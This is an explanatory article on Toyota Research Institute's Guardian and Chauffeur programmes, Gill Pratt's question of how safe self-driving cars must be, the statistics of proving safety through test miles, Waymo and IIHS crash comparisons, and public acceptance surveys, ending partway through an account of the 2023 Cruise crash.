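# Toyota Research Institute and the question of how safe is safe enough for self-driving cars

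## What is Toyota Research Institute, and what did it set out to build?

Toyota Research Institute (TRI) is the American research company of the Japanese carmaker Toyota. It works on automated driving, robotics, artificial intelligence and new materials. Toyota announced it in November 2015 and opened its first two offices in January 2016, in Palo Alto, California, near Stanford University, and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Toyota (2016) committed an initial $1 billion over five years. In 2017 TRI's chief executive, Gill Pratt, asked first the industry and then the US Congress about self-driving cars: "How safe is safe enough?" He was asking how low the crash rate of a car without a human driver must be before society should allow it on the roads, and who should set that figure.

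Pratt came to Toyota from DARPA, the US defence research agency, where he managed robotics programmes. He later told Ross in *The Masterminds Behind Toyota’s Self-Driving Cars*, an interview for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that his background in robots had made him something of an outsider to the car industry. He could not sleep the night after he signed his contract, and began multiplying the number of cars by the miles driven to work out how good automated driving would have to be across a whole fleet.

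At CES, the annual consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, Pratt presented four mandates for the new company, according to Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2016 CES* (2016). The first was to make cars safer, with the ultimate goal of "a car that is incapable of causing a crash", whatever the driver's skill or condition. This goal allows for crashes that other road users cause, and it applies to cars with human drivers as well. The second mandate was to give mobility to people who cannot drive. The other two were to apply Toyota's knowledge of moving people to robots for the home and to speed up the discovery of materials.

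TRI began with nearly 30 university projects. A Stanford team studied how a car should respond to things nobody had anticipated, such as debris falling off a truck, which behaves partly like another car and partly like a pedestrian. An MIT team worked on cars that could explain their own unexpected manoeuvres afterwards.

### Where Pratt made the argument

Pratt made the case about safety on five main occasions.

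- **CES, January 2016.** While introducing TRI, Pratt told the audience that the industry had done well so far because most driving is easy, and that TRI would work on the hard part.
- **CES, January 2017.** Pratt built a whole speech around the question of how safe is safe enough. The text is in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017).
- **IEEE Spectrum, January 2017.** At Toyota's stand at the same show, Pratt spoke to Ackerman, in *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*. He held that engineers should not choose the threshold for everyone else, and that the choice belonged to government and the people whom the cars would affect.
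- **US House of Representatives, 14 February 2017.** Pratt told a subcommittee that policymakers would have to answer the question before developers could finish testing and put the cars into use. The record of the hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Self-Driving Cars* (2018), also has him asking for one national framework in place of differing state laws.
- **CES, January 2019.** Pratt turned to what carmakers should do while the question stayed open, in a speech that TRI published as *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019).

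Three claims recur in these appearances. Millions of test miles are too few to show that a car is reliable enough for the roughly one trillion miles that Toyotas travel in a year. People tolerate errors from human drivers that they will not tolerate from machines. No company was close to building a Level 5 car, which can drive itself anywhere at any time.

### The levels of automation

Level 5 is the top of a scale that the engineering body SAE International publishes. Pratt spent much of the 2017 speech on this scale because press reports kept confusing its levels.

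| SAE level | Who does what | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The car controls either its speed or its steering, and the driver does the rest. | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. |
| Level 2 | The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road all the time. | On a highway the car holds its lane, and the driver brakes for debris that the sensors missed. |
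| Level 3 | The car drives itself and the driver may look away, but must take over when asked. | In a traffic jam the driver reads email until a chime sounds. |
| Level 4 | The car drives itself with no human fallback, but only within stated limits of place, weather, speed or time. | A taxi with an empty driver's seat carries passengers around one city. |
| Level 5 | The car drives itself anywhere, at any time, in any conditions a human driver could handle. | The owner sleeps while the car goes from any address to any other, at night, in the rain. |

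Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 is a large step. At 65 miles per hour a car covers nearly 100 feet a second, so it must detect trouble almost 1,500 feet ahead to give a distracted driver 15 seconds of warning. It must also never miss a situation that requires a human, because nobody else is watching. Pratt thought that Level 3 might therefore prove as hard as Level 4. At the House hearing, Anders Karrberg of Volvo confirmed that the company was aiming for Level 4 out of concern about drivers having to take back control within seconds.

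The limits in the definition of Level 4 make up the car's *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. For example, a shuttle might be designed to carry shoppers only around a town centre, by day, in dry weather and at no more than 20 miles per hour. Those four restrictions are its operational design domain, so the shuttle has to stay in the depot if it snows.

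Two Level 4 cars can therefore differ enormously. Pratt told Ackerman that "full autonomy" could describe a car alone in its own lane, like a train on rails, or a car in the worst traffic in Rome in the rain. He advised asking any company that used the phrase which places, hours, weather and traffic it had in mind. In the later interview with Ross, he expected Level 4 to reach cities first at low speeds, where a car can stop for almost anything, as street trolleys do. He also considered highways a candidate because few kinds of road user can get onto them, though objects such as mattresses may still fall off car roofs.

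### Chauffeur and Guardian

TRI pursued two systems at once: Chauffeur, which drives in place of the human, and Guardian, which leaves the human driving and steps in only to prevent a crash. In the full text of his 2017 speech, Pratt applied the name Chauffeur to everything from Level 2 to Level 5, but by 2019 he used it only for Levels 4 and 5.

Chauffeur and Guardian both need software for perception, which works out what is around the car, and for planning, which chooses its path. Pratt described this software as basically the same in the two systems, and TRI said its Platform 2.1 test car ran both on one set of sensors and cameras. Chauffeur controls the brakes and steering throughout the journey, while Guardian monitors the road continuously but acts only when it detects a likely crash. It first warns the driver with lights and sounds and, if that is not enough, briefly changes the car's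 speed or direction. Pratt counted anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking as early forms of Guardian.

Guardian does not fit naturally on the SAE scale, as Ryan Eustice, who led automated driving at TRI, pointed out in Mobility Engineering Technology's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*. The levels measure how much of the driving a machine does, and Guardian does none of it until the last few seconds before a potential crash.

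Pratt told Ackerman that the choice between the systems comes down to "who guards whom". At Level 2, the human guards the machine, which requires constant attention, and people are bad at that. With Guardian, the machine guards the human. Human and machine complement each other because machines can watch the road without tiring and people are better at predicting what other people will do.

The reversal also lowers the standard that the machine has to meet. If a Guardian fails to recognise a hazard, the driver is no worse off than in an ordinary car, whereas a Chauffeur that fails to recognise it may hit it. A Guardian that prevented one crash in three would save many lives, but a Chauffeur with large gaps in its competence could not go on sale. This advantage depends on Guardian almost never swerving or braking without cause, and on drivers not paying less attention because they know it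 is there.

Guardian also complicates the question of how safe is safe enough. Ross suggested to Pratt that Chauffeur could hardly ever succeed, since it would have to beat a human who already had Guardian. Pratt said people in the field had discussed this a lot. He asked whether the standard should be a person in a basic car or a person in a car with active safety systems, but did not choose between them. The choice matters because every improvement in driver assistance lowers the crash rate of human drivers and so raises the standard for a car that replaces them.

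### The turn to Guardian

At CES 2019, Pratt announced that TRI had put most of its effort over the past year into Guardian. He began by describing a three-car crash from the previous summer, in which nobody was hurt. It happened around a Lexus test car that was gathering data on tunnels and bridges in the left-most lane of Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area. A human was driving with the automation off, but the car's sensors were recording.

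TRI's engineers turned the recording into a simulation, used it to work out what Guardian could have done, and then staged the scene on a test track with real vehicles and a soft dummy car. The best option was to accelerate out of the way, which might also have made room for the other cars. Pratt concluded that a future Guardian could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The exercise supports only the narrower conclusion that an escape existed and a car could carry it out. Because the engineers already knew how the crash would go, it doesn't show whether Guardian would have found the same escape in traffic, when first meeting the situation.

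The main technical advance of that year was what TRI called *blended envelope control*. In a modern fighter jet, the pilot's stick does not move the control surfaces directly. Thousands of times a second, a computer reads the pilot's intention and moves the surfaces to match while keeping the aircraft stable and within safe limits. TRI wanted the same for cars. The driver would feel in full control most of the time, but near the edge of the safe envelope the system would begin to nudge the car back, with no sudden switch between human and machine. Toyota explained in a release that this is harder on the road than in the air, because a jet's envelope follows from the aircraft's dynamics, while a car's also depends on everything nearby and what each of those things will do next. The system therefore has to solve much of Chauffeur's perception and prediction problem, at least for the moments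 before a crash.

Pratt gave a moral reason for the new priority. Chauffeur was hard to build, he argued, and society might take a long time to accept the deaths it would still cause. In the meantime, carmakers had "a moral obligation" to use automation to prevent as many deaths as they could, without delay. The case for acting early is strong, since in 2017 Pratt had expected cars at Level 4 and above to take decades to make up a significant share of the American fleet. But his argument is a weaker guide to how a company should divide its money, because nobody had shown how many lives a dollar spent on Guardian would save compared with a dollar spent on bringing Chauffeur forward.

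Driver assistance is also a product Toyota sells. In a white paper, Toyota (2022) described emergency braking and lane keeping as standard equipment on nearly every model and trim level in the United States. Robotaxis threaten Toyota's car sales. At the House hearing where Pratt testified, Joseph Okpaku of the ride-hailing company Lyft predicted that shared driverless cars would greatly reduce the demand for car ownership. Pratt told Ackerman that Toyota had no trouble selling cars and could therefore use a trade show to educate. His claims about test miles and Level 5 can be checked regardless of Toyota's interests. The preference for Guardian deserves more caution, since both the moral argument and Toyota's commercial interest favored it, and Pratt offered Guardian to the rest of the industry in the same speech.

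### What Toyota built afterwards

The simplest forms of Guardian were on the road before Pratt named the idea, as emergency braking in Toyota's ordinary driver-assistance package, Toyota Safety Sense. The fuller version stayed in research, though the 2022 white paper still gave it priority. MIT Mechanical Engineering's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* describes a talk in which John Leonard, an MIT professor who worked with TRI, demonstrated the fuller version. The system detected that the driver was not paying attention, took over the car, and later offered to hand it back. This went well beyond the brief correction Pratt had described in 2017.

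By November 2023 TRI was presenting the work under other names. Toyota Research Institute (2023) invited journalists to a California racetrack to see a Toyota Supra that could drift by itself, a Lexus that dodged obstacles at high speed, and an AI coach for drivers. TRI wanted to teach software an expert driver's skills so that it could help an ordinary driver on black ice. The team said its research was aimed at active safety, "not at self-driving robotaxis". Avinash Balachandran, who directed the team, repeated the 2019 reasoning almost unchanged, saying the technology might save more lives if it reached more people sooner. He was still making that case at the MOVE 2026 conference, where MOVEMNT (2026) interviewed him as a vice president of TRI.

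Toyota pursued Chauffeur largely through other companies. In January 2021 it expanded a sister company of TRI into a group called Woven Planet, led by James Kuffner, who had been one of TRI's first research directors. Three months later Woven Planet agreed to buy Level 5, Lyft's self-driving division, for about $550 million (Woven Planet, 2021).

The successor company, Woven by Toyota, still works with TRI. Its job advertisement *Staff Machine Learning Engineer* describes a joint project to build a simulator that learns from video and can test "end-to-end" driving, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. Some years earlier, Pratt told Ross that companies that tried this approach had generally found it did not work very well.

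Toyota's largest step towards driverless cars came through Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009. In April 2025, Toyota announced a preliminary agreement with Waymo covering a new vehicle for driverless services and the use of Waymo's technology in privately owned cars (Toyota, 2025). Vimal (2026) reported in *Toyota backs Tier IV in level 4 autonomous vehicle push* that Toyota bought a minority stake in Tier IV, a Japanese developer of self-driving software, in June 2026. In September, Loupia (2026) reported in *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028* that Toyota plans to reach Level 4 in commercial vehicles by 2030 and to offer a system it labels "Level 2++" in private cars from 2028. SAE has no "Level 2++" and would class the system as Level 2, which means the driver must still watch the road.

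On 30 October 2026, Toyota (2026) and Waymo announced that Toyota will build electric bZ4X cars for the robotaxi plan at its Takaoka plant in Japan and fit Waymo's hardware there. Testing in Japan starts in 2027, with the United Kingdom and other markets to follow. The two companies said only that they would continue to explore the technology for privately owned cars.

This differs from the arrangement Pratt described in 2019, when Toyota planned to make Guardian standard on the e-Palette, its vehicle for shared transport services. An operator could then use any company's Chauffeur, with Toyota's system as an independent second check. The announcement with Waymo doesn't mention such a check.

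## How many miles would it take to show that a self-driving car is safe?

Pratt's argument about test miles involves three different distances. He used the trillion miles that Toyotas travel in a year to convey how reliable a fully automated car must be. Comparing the death rate of driverless cars with that of human drivers takes hundreds of millions or billions of miles on real roads. Pratt asked Congress to accept billions of simulated miles as equivalent to road testing.

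### Pratt's trillion miles

At CES in 2016, Pratt said that the industry had so far measured the reliability of its cars in millions of miles, and that full autonomy needed "trillion-mile reliability". Toyota Research Institute published his arithmetic with the speech. Toyota sells about 10 million vehicles a year and each lasts about 10 years, so roughly 100 million are in service at any time. If each is driven 10,000 miles a year, the fleet covers a trillion miles a year.

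Pratt gave an amount of driving but did not say what would count as a failure or how many he would allow. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, took as its human benchmark the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a trillion miles of driving would bring about 10,900 deaths. If Pratt meant one fatal failure per trillion miles, the car would have to be some 10,000 times safer than human drivers. A car twice as safe as human drivers would still have about 5,450 deaths over that distance.

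Pratt is unlikely to have meant anything so strict. A year later he told Ackerman that the standard was "some multiple" of human performance, and gave examples ranging from 1 percent better to ten times better. In the same interview he described the trillion miles as a testing problem. Cars worldwide travel about 10 trillion miles a year, so a few million test miles cover very little of what could happen to them.

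The phrase is useful as a reminder that a situation too rare for any test fleet to encounter will occur often across 100 million cars, but it is a poor target. The "millions of miles" of 2016 were also the distance companies had driven, not the distance between failures. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in automated mode from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, or one every 118,000 miles, though seven were too minor to require a report to the state.

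### Real miles and statistical proof

Kalra and Paddock started with the easiest case, asking how far a fleet with no fatal crashes must drive to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

Let R be the probability that a car completes one mile without a death. The probability that it completes n miles without one is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A clean record is convincing only if a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would rarely achieve it by luck. Confidence of 95 percent (C = 0.95) means that luck would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time, so Rⁿ must equal 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the distance:

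n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, R is 0.9999999891. The top of the fraction is about −3.0 and the bottom about −0.0000000109, so n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that distance.

Human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance. As a rule of thumb, having no deaths is good evidence only when about three would be expected. If the fleet has one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Lowering the confidence to 50 percent, which carmakers sometimes use for components, cuts the distance required with no deaths to about 64 million miles, but then a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass half the time.

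Real fleets will have fatal crashes, and their makers will want to show that they are better than human drivers, not merely no worse. For this Kalra and Paddock used a second formula:

n = λ₁ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the fleet's true rate. Setting z₁ to 1.645 gives at most a 5 percent chance of passing a fleet that is no better than human drivers. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance, called the *power* of the test, of recognising a fleet that really is better. For a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human one, the formula gives 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars.

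So many miles are needed because deaths are rare and their number varies by chance. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99. Counts of rare events typically vary by about their square root, which here is about 10. The gap of 25 deaths is two and a half times that, just large enough for the test to detect reliably. Over a tenth of the distance, the counts would be about 12 and 10, too close to tell the fleets apart.

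| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures at all (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

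Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that a fleet causes fewer injuries takes about one-seventieth of the distance. The size of the improvement matters even more, because the calculation squares the difference between the fleet's rate and the human rate. A fleet only 5 percent better than human drivers would need 215 billion miles to show a lower death rate, 19 times as many as a fleet 20 percent better. The second formula assumes at least about 30 deaths in the fleet, so it does not suit very large improvements, for which 275 million miles remains the minimum.

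Kalra and Paddock called even these distances optimistic. They treated the human rate as exactly known, although police records miss many injuries and crashes, and the rate changes over time. Deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Developers also keep changing the software, so miles driven with an old version may no longer count.

At the 2017 House hearing, General Motors vice president Mike Ableson said that the company's test vehicles would supply "statistically significant data" to prove they were ready to drive without a human. But GM had only a little over 50 of them, and on RAND's assumptions, 50 cars would take about six years to show a 20 percent reduction in crashes and about 1,000 years to show the same reduction in deaths. Kalra told the same hearing that nobody yet had a practical way to prove such cars safe before consumers used them, according to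 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

### Simulated miles

Pratt told the subcommittee that developers needed billions of computer-simulated miles, and that regulators should accept these as equivalent to real ones if there was "adequate evidence of validity". The number is of the same order as RAND's. His main argument, though, was that the quality of the miles matters, because a car can drive many easy miles without its makers learning much.

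Pratt thought public reporting made this worse. California required developers to report how often their automated systems disengaged and a human had to take over. Because the figures were public, he argued, companies had a reason to test on easy roads. Ableson disagreed, noting that General Motors was testing in San Francisco, a very difficult environment, and publishing its figures anyway. General Motors' example shows that a company can choose to test on difficult roads despite the incentive.

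Jan Schakowsky, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Toyota in a follow-up question how many miles its automated cars had driven and in what conditions. Toyota's written reply of March 2017, signed by its vice president for government affairs, is in the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives. Toyota declined to give either detail "for proprietary reasons", saying only that it tested Chauffeur on closed courses in three states and on public roads in Michigan, always with a safety driver. It then repeated Pratt's request about simulation almost word for word. Making that request while withholding test details was awkward, because outsiders can judge a simulator only by comparing it with physical tests.

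Simulation can find crashes in far fewer miles than driving on real roads. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 is difficult and that a car crashes in one of every 1,000 difficult miles. It would crash once in 10 million miles on ordinary roads, but once in 1,000 miles in a simulator that runs only the difficult ones. To turn this into a crash rate for real roads, however, engineers must know how often each kind of difficulty occurs there, which they learn by driving. The calculation also leaves out any danger that nobody thought to simulate.

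Pratt knew that simulations can mislead. He quoted to Ackerman a remark by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who sat on TRI's advisory board, that simulations are "doomed to succeed". The people who build a simulator tend to share the assumptions of the people who build the car, so the car does well in a simulation that leaves out the conditions in which it would fail. TRI used physical tests to check its simulator, but it could seldom use real cars to stage the crashes, near misses and enraged driving that it most wanted to simulate. Engineers therefore have the least evidence that a simulator is accurate in the situations where they most need to use it.

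Anders Karrberg of Volvo told the hearing that the company would feed about 50,000 real crashes into a computer and work out how an automated car could have avoided each one. Real crashes help a simulation represent human error accurately, but they contain few of the mistakes that only a machine would make, such as misreading an object that any person would recognise.

Pratt also hoped that *formal methods* would help. These use mathematical proof to show that a program behaves correctly in every situation of a defined kind. A proof would not depend on the number of miles driven. For example, it might show that a car always keeps enough distance to stop, as long as its sensors report the positions of other vehicles correctly. That condition is hard to prove because deep learning, the technique behind most machine perception, offers no guarantee of correct behaviour over all possible inputs.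 Pratt said formal methods were very hard to apply at the time, and TRI was trying to combine them with simulation.

He did not tell Congress what evidence of validity would be enough. Kalra asked for independent checks on any new testing method, whoever developed it. Independent checks are the better rule for simulation, because the company that builds the simulator usually also wants to sell the car.

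### What driverless cars have shown

Since then, Waymo has driven far enough on real roads to settle part of the question. It published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compared its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. Waymo gives each result as a percentage and a number of crashes avoided, which can be used to calculate the approximate totals.

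| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,025 | about 185 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment | about 435 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |

Gaps this large cannot be due to chance, because Waymo has driven well beyond the 161 million miles that RAND calculated it would take to detect even a 20 percent improvement in the injury rate. People outside the cars also seem to benefit. Quartz (2026) reported 93 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, based on an earlier version of the analysis that ran through March.

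These miles came from a commercial service, though. Kalra and Paddock were right that a test fleet could not drive enough miles to prove safety before launch. They had recommended limited pilot studies as an intermediate step, and a service that expands city by city has in effect supplied the missing evidence.

The crash record also doesn't show why the cars do well, because it measures the combined effect of everything, including the choice of streets. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) cites the record as validation of ten engineering lessons, the first of which is that cameras alone are not enough. Testing that lesson would require a comparison with a similar fleet that uses only cameras.

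A company's analysis of its own product needs an outside check, and in July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, provided one. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Per million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported. Over 50 million miles, that is about 64 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 200.

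The Institute's percentage is lower than Waymo's, but the two do not conflict, because the Institute also counted crashes without injuries and its data stop 18 months earlier. Its result for Austin is more troubling, because Waymo's crash rate there was higher than human drivers'. Data from a single city cover fewer miles, so chance affects the result more. Even so, the average over several cities does not guarantee a similar result in the next one.

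Hughes (2026) objected in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Companies report driverless crashes to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, while most human crashes enter the statistics through the police, who don't hear about many minor ones. Kalra and Paddock cited an estimate that including unreported crashes would double the national crash rate, from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. An analyst must therefore decide which of Waymo's crashes the police would have recorded, and counting too many or too few skews the comparison with human drivers. Serious injuries leave much less room for this error, so the 95 percent figure is more reliable in this respect, though it rests on only about three Waymo crashes.

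### Which human drivers?

All these percentages depend on the human benchmark, the human drivers' crash rate used for comparison. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, excluding freeways. Its results imply that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. The national figure in the RAND report is 0.77 injuries per million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles of human driving would result in about 209 injuries, and Waymo's 185 or so injury crashes would look barely better.

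That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, because city streets have more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians per mile than the country as a whole, and the two figures do not count quite the same thing. But it shows how much the choice of benchmark can change the answer, and why the Institute was right to compare drivers in the same places and years. Timing also matters. One data file in a release by Waymo (2025) has a benchmark labelled 2022, although the driving it covers runs to June 2025. If human drivers became safer or more dangerous between those dates, that comparison is slightly off.

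The average for human drivers also includes people who drive drunk or distracted. In the figures Kalra and Paddock used, alcohol played a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes and distraction in 10 percent. A robotaxi therefore benefits someone who would otherwise have driven home sober and alert less than the average suggests, and someone who would have driven home drunk more. Pratt's driver with Guardian would be an even stricter benchmark. The best benchmark for deciding whether a service makes a city's roads safer is the driving it replaces, but nobody can observe that directly.

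A reduction in deaths remains the hardest safety claim to test. Waymo's headline comparison groups fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes, so the 95 percent reduction does not show how much the cars reduce deaths alone. Even a fleet that had driven 270 million miles without a death would narrowly fail to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 2.94 deaths over that distance, and the probability of having none by luck is e^−2.94, or about 5.3 percent. The test allows no more than 5 percent, so the fleet would need about 5 million more miles without a death to pass.

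The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's cars. It covers rural highways, motorcycles and every kind of weather, while Quartz noted that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Kalra and Paddock chose the national rate for Level 5 cars and wrote that more limited systems need a different benchmark. If the death rate on Waymo's streets were half the national rate, the imaginary fleet would need to drive 550 million miles without a death to pass.

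## Do people forgive human drivers more than machines, and should they?

At CES in January 2017, Pratt asked the audience to imagine fully self-driving cars exactly as safe, on average, as human drivers. About 35,000 people had died on American roads the year before, so about as many would still die each year, but with machines driving. In return, the country would have more convenience, less traffic and less damage to the environment. Pratt then supposed the cars were twice as safe, which would cut the deaths to 17,500 a year, and asked whether people would accept that.

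In the thought experiment, Pratt both judged what people should accept and predicted what they would accept. On whether they should accept 35,000 deaths, he said that "rationally, perhaps the answer should be yes", according to the transcript from Toyota Research Institute. If so, the case for accepting 17,500 is much stronger. But he predicted that people would reject a machine only as safe as a human, for emotional reasons. He doubted that they would accept one twice as safe either, because people had historically shown almost no tolerance for deaths caused by flaws in machines.

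Pratt gave Ackerman two reasons for his prediction. When a human driver crashes, other people can imagine making the same mistake, and he worried that nobody would feel this empathy for a machine. He also said that plane crashes frighten people out of all proportion to the risk, although flying is by far the safest way to travel per mile. This comparison only partly supports his prediction, since most people who hear about a plane crash still fly.

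Another possible reason is what psychologists call *betrayal aversion*. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2 percent chance of not working. The other had a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. People preferred the first, although it protected them less. A car sold as a way to prevent crashes may provoke the same reaction when it causes one.

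### What people say they would accept

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, measured the double standard indirectly. According to Insurance Journal (2018), they surveyed a convenience sample of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. About half judged a series of death rates from human-driven cars, and the rest judged the same rates from self-driving cars. For each rate, respondents chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers then worked out which death rate a given share of each group would accept. To be accepted by the same share, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars.

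In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar ratio. Respondents also said they accept little risk from human drivers.

| Deaths per 100,000 people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rate that half would accept from human-driven cars | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Rate that half would accept from self-driving cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |
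| Actual rate on the roads | 8.5 | 18.8 |

In South Korea the actual death rate was more than eight times what half the respondents would accept from human drivers, and in China it was about 90 times. Yet people in both countries use the roads every day, so the stated limits are a poor guide to what people will tolerate. The ratio between the limits for human-driven and self-driving cars is more informative, because both groups of respondents had the same difficulty judging very small numbers.

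Liu and colleagues also asked students to imagine a taxi ride with a human or machine driver that was as safe as the average human driver. On a scale from 1 to 10, 273 South Korean students rated their willingness to ride at 6.1 with the human and 4.6 with the machine. Another 120 South Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe. They rated their willingness at 5.6, which was not significantly different from the rating for the human driver, though they still reported more fear. The experiment suggests that a fivefold improvement is about enough, but a smaller one might be too, because nobody rated a taxi two or three times as safe.

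These results complicate Pratt's emotional explanation. Fear helped to explain why students were less willing to ride in the self-driving taxi, but lower trust, not fear, explained why they found its risks less acceptable. The researchers had told them that the two drivers were equally safe. Some students may not have believed this, which is different from rejecting a machine they knew to be safe.

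### Drivers who think they are better than average

Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, asked American drivers how safely they drove and how safe a self-driving car should be. The sample was about 500 people, according to the radio programme The Loh Down on Science. Most drivers rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they thought they were before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one, or allow such cars on public roads.

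Someone who drives well has good reason to ask for more than average safety. The MIT Press Reader's *Who’s Afraid of Driverless Cars?* explains that a car 10 percent safer than the average driver has nine crashes for every ten that average drivers have, so a much better driver would be less safe in it. Drivers differ a lot. In the United States in 2017, according to Open Road Law Blog's *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough* (2019), 26.3 of every 100,000 men aged 20 to 24 died in motor vehicle crashes, compared with 6.2 of every 100,000 women aged 60 to 64. These figures aren't adjusted for how far each group travels, so they overstate or understate the difference in skill by an unknown amount.

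Too many people believe they are among the good drivers. Shariff and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,566 Americans in total. In the first, 1,745 people estimated what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 percent. That answer alone does not prove overconfidence, because most people could be safer than the mean if a minority were very dangerous. In the second, 896 people ranked themselves against other drivers. The median person claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers, when an accurate median would be about 50 percent.

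People who rated themselves highly as drivers also demanded more of a self-driving car. Only 11 percent of people in the first experiment would ride in one that was 10 percent safer than the average driver, but many would also have turned down a human driver with that record. In the third experiment, with 1,925 people in May 2018, people held self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers, but they also expected a hired human driver to be well above average. On average, they wanted a human ride-share driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent.

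The researchers then tried to reduce this overconfidence by telling half the participants that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one example. The average self-rating fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and people demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not measurably change. Overconfidence goes along with high demands of self-driving cars, but correcting it may not lower those demands. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, nevertheless blames overconfidence for slowing the adoption of driverless cars in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026).

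### What people do now that they can ride

Almost everyone in these experiments was judging a hypothetical car. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, but few Americans have used one. In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), a February survey, 71 percent said they would be uncomfortable riding in one and 7 percent said they would be very or extremely comfortable. In May, 61 percent of the 1,112 adults in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) were unenthusiastic about the technology. Waymo's cars have been on Los Angeles streets for some time, but only 5 percent of 1,280 county residents said they had recently used a driverless taxi service, according to the University of Southern California's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

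On injuries, Waymo's cars already meet the standard people set in the experiments, a fourfold or fivefold improvement over human drivers. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes, which makes its cars between five and six times as safe by that measure. The Insurance Institute's figure of 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes makes them about three times as safe. If people really accepted machines that met their standard, more of them should be comfortable with the cars by now. Many have probably never seen the figures, and others may not believe them. But hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 survey of 2,081 people in which trust stayed limited even when respondents were asked to suppose that the cars were completely safe, which suggests that no safety figure would be enough for some people.

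Experience may matter more. In a survey of 8,567 people by the TBD National Center at the University of Texas, those who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone in one. Part of this difference must arise because people who are already comfortable try it first. Even so, stated demands don't stop everyone from riding. One part of Pratt's prediction remains untested, because riders have accepted a machine that appears much safer than a human driver, and nobody has offered the public a large service that is only equally safe.

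### The Cruise crash

The best-known crash of a driverless taxi seems at first to prove Pratt right. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The human driver fled. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

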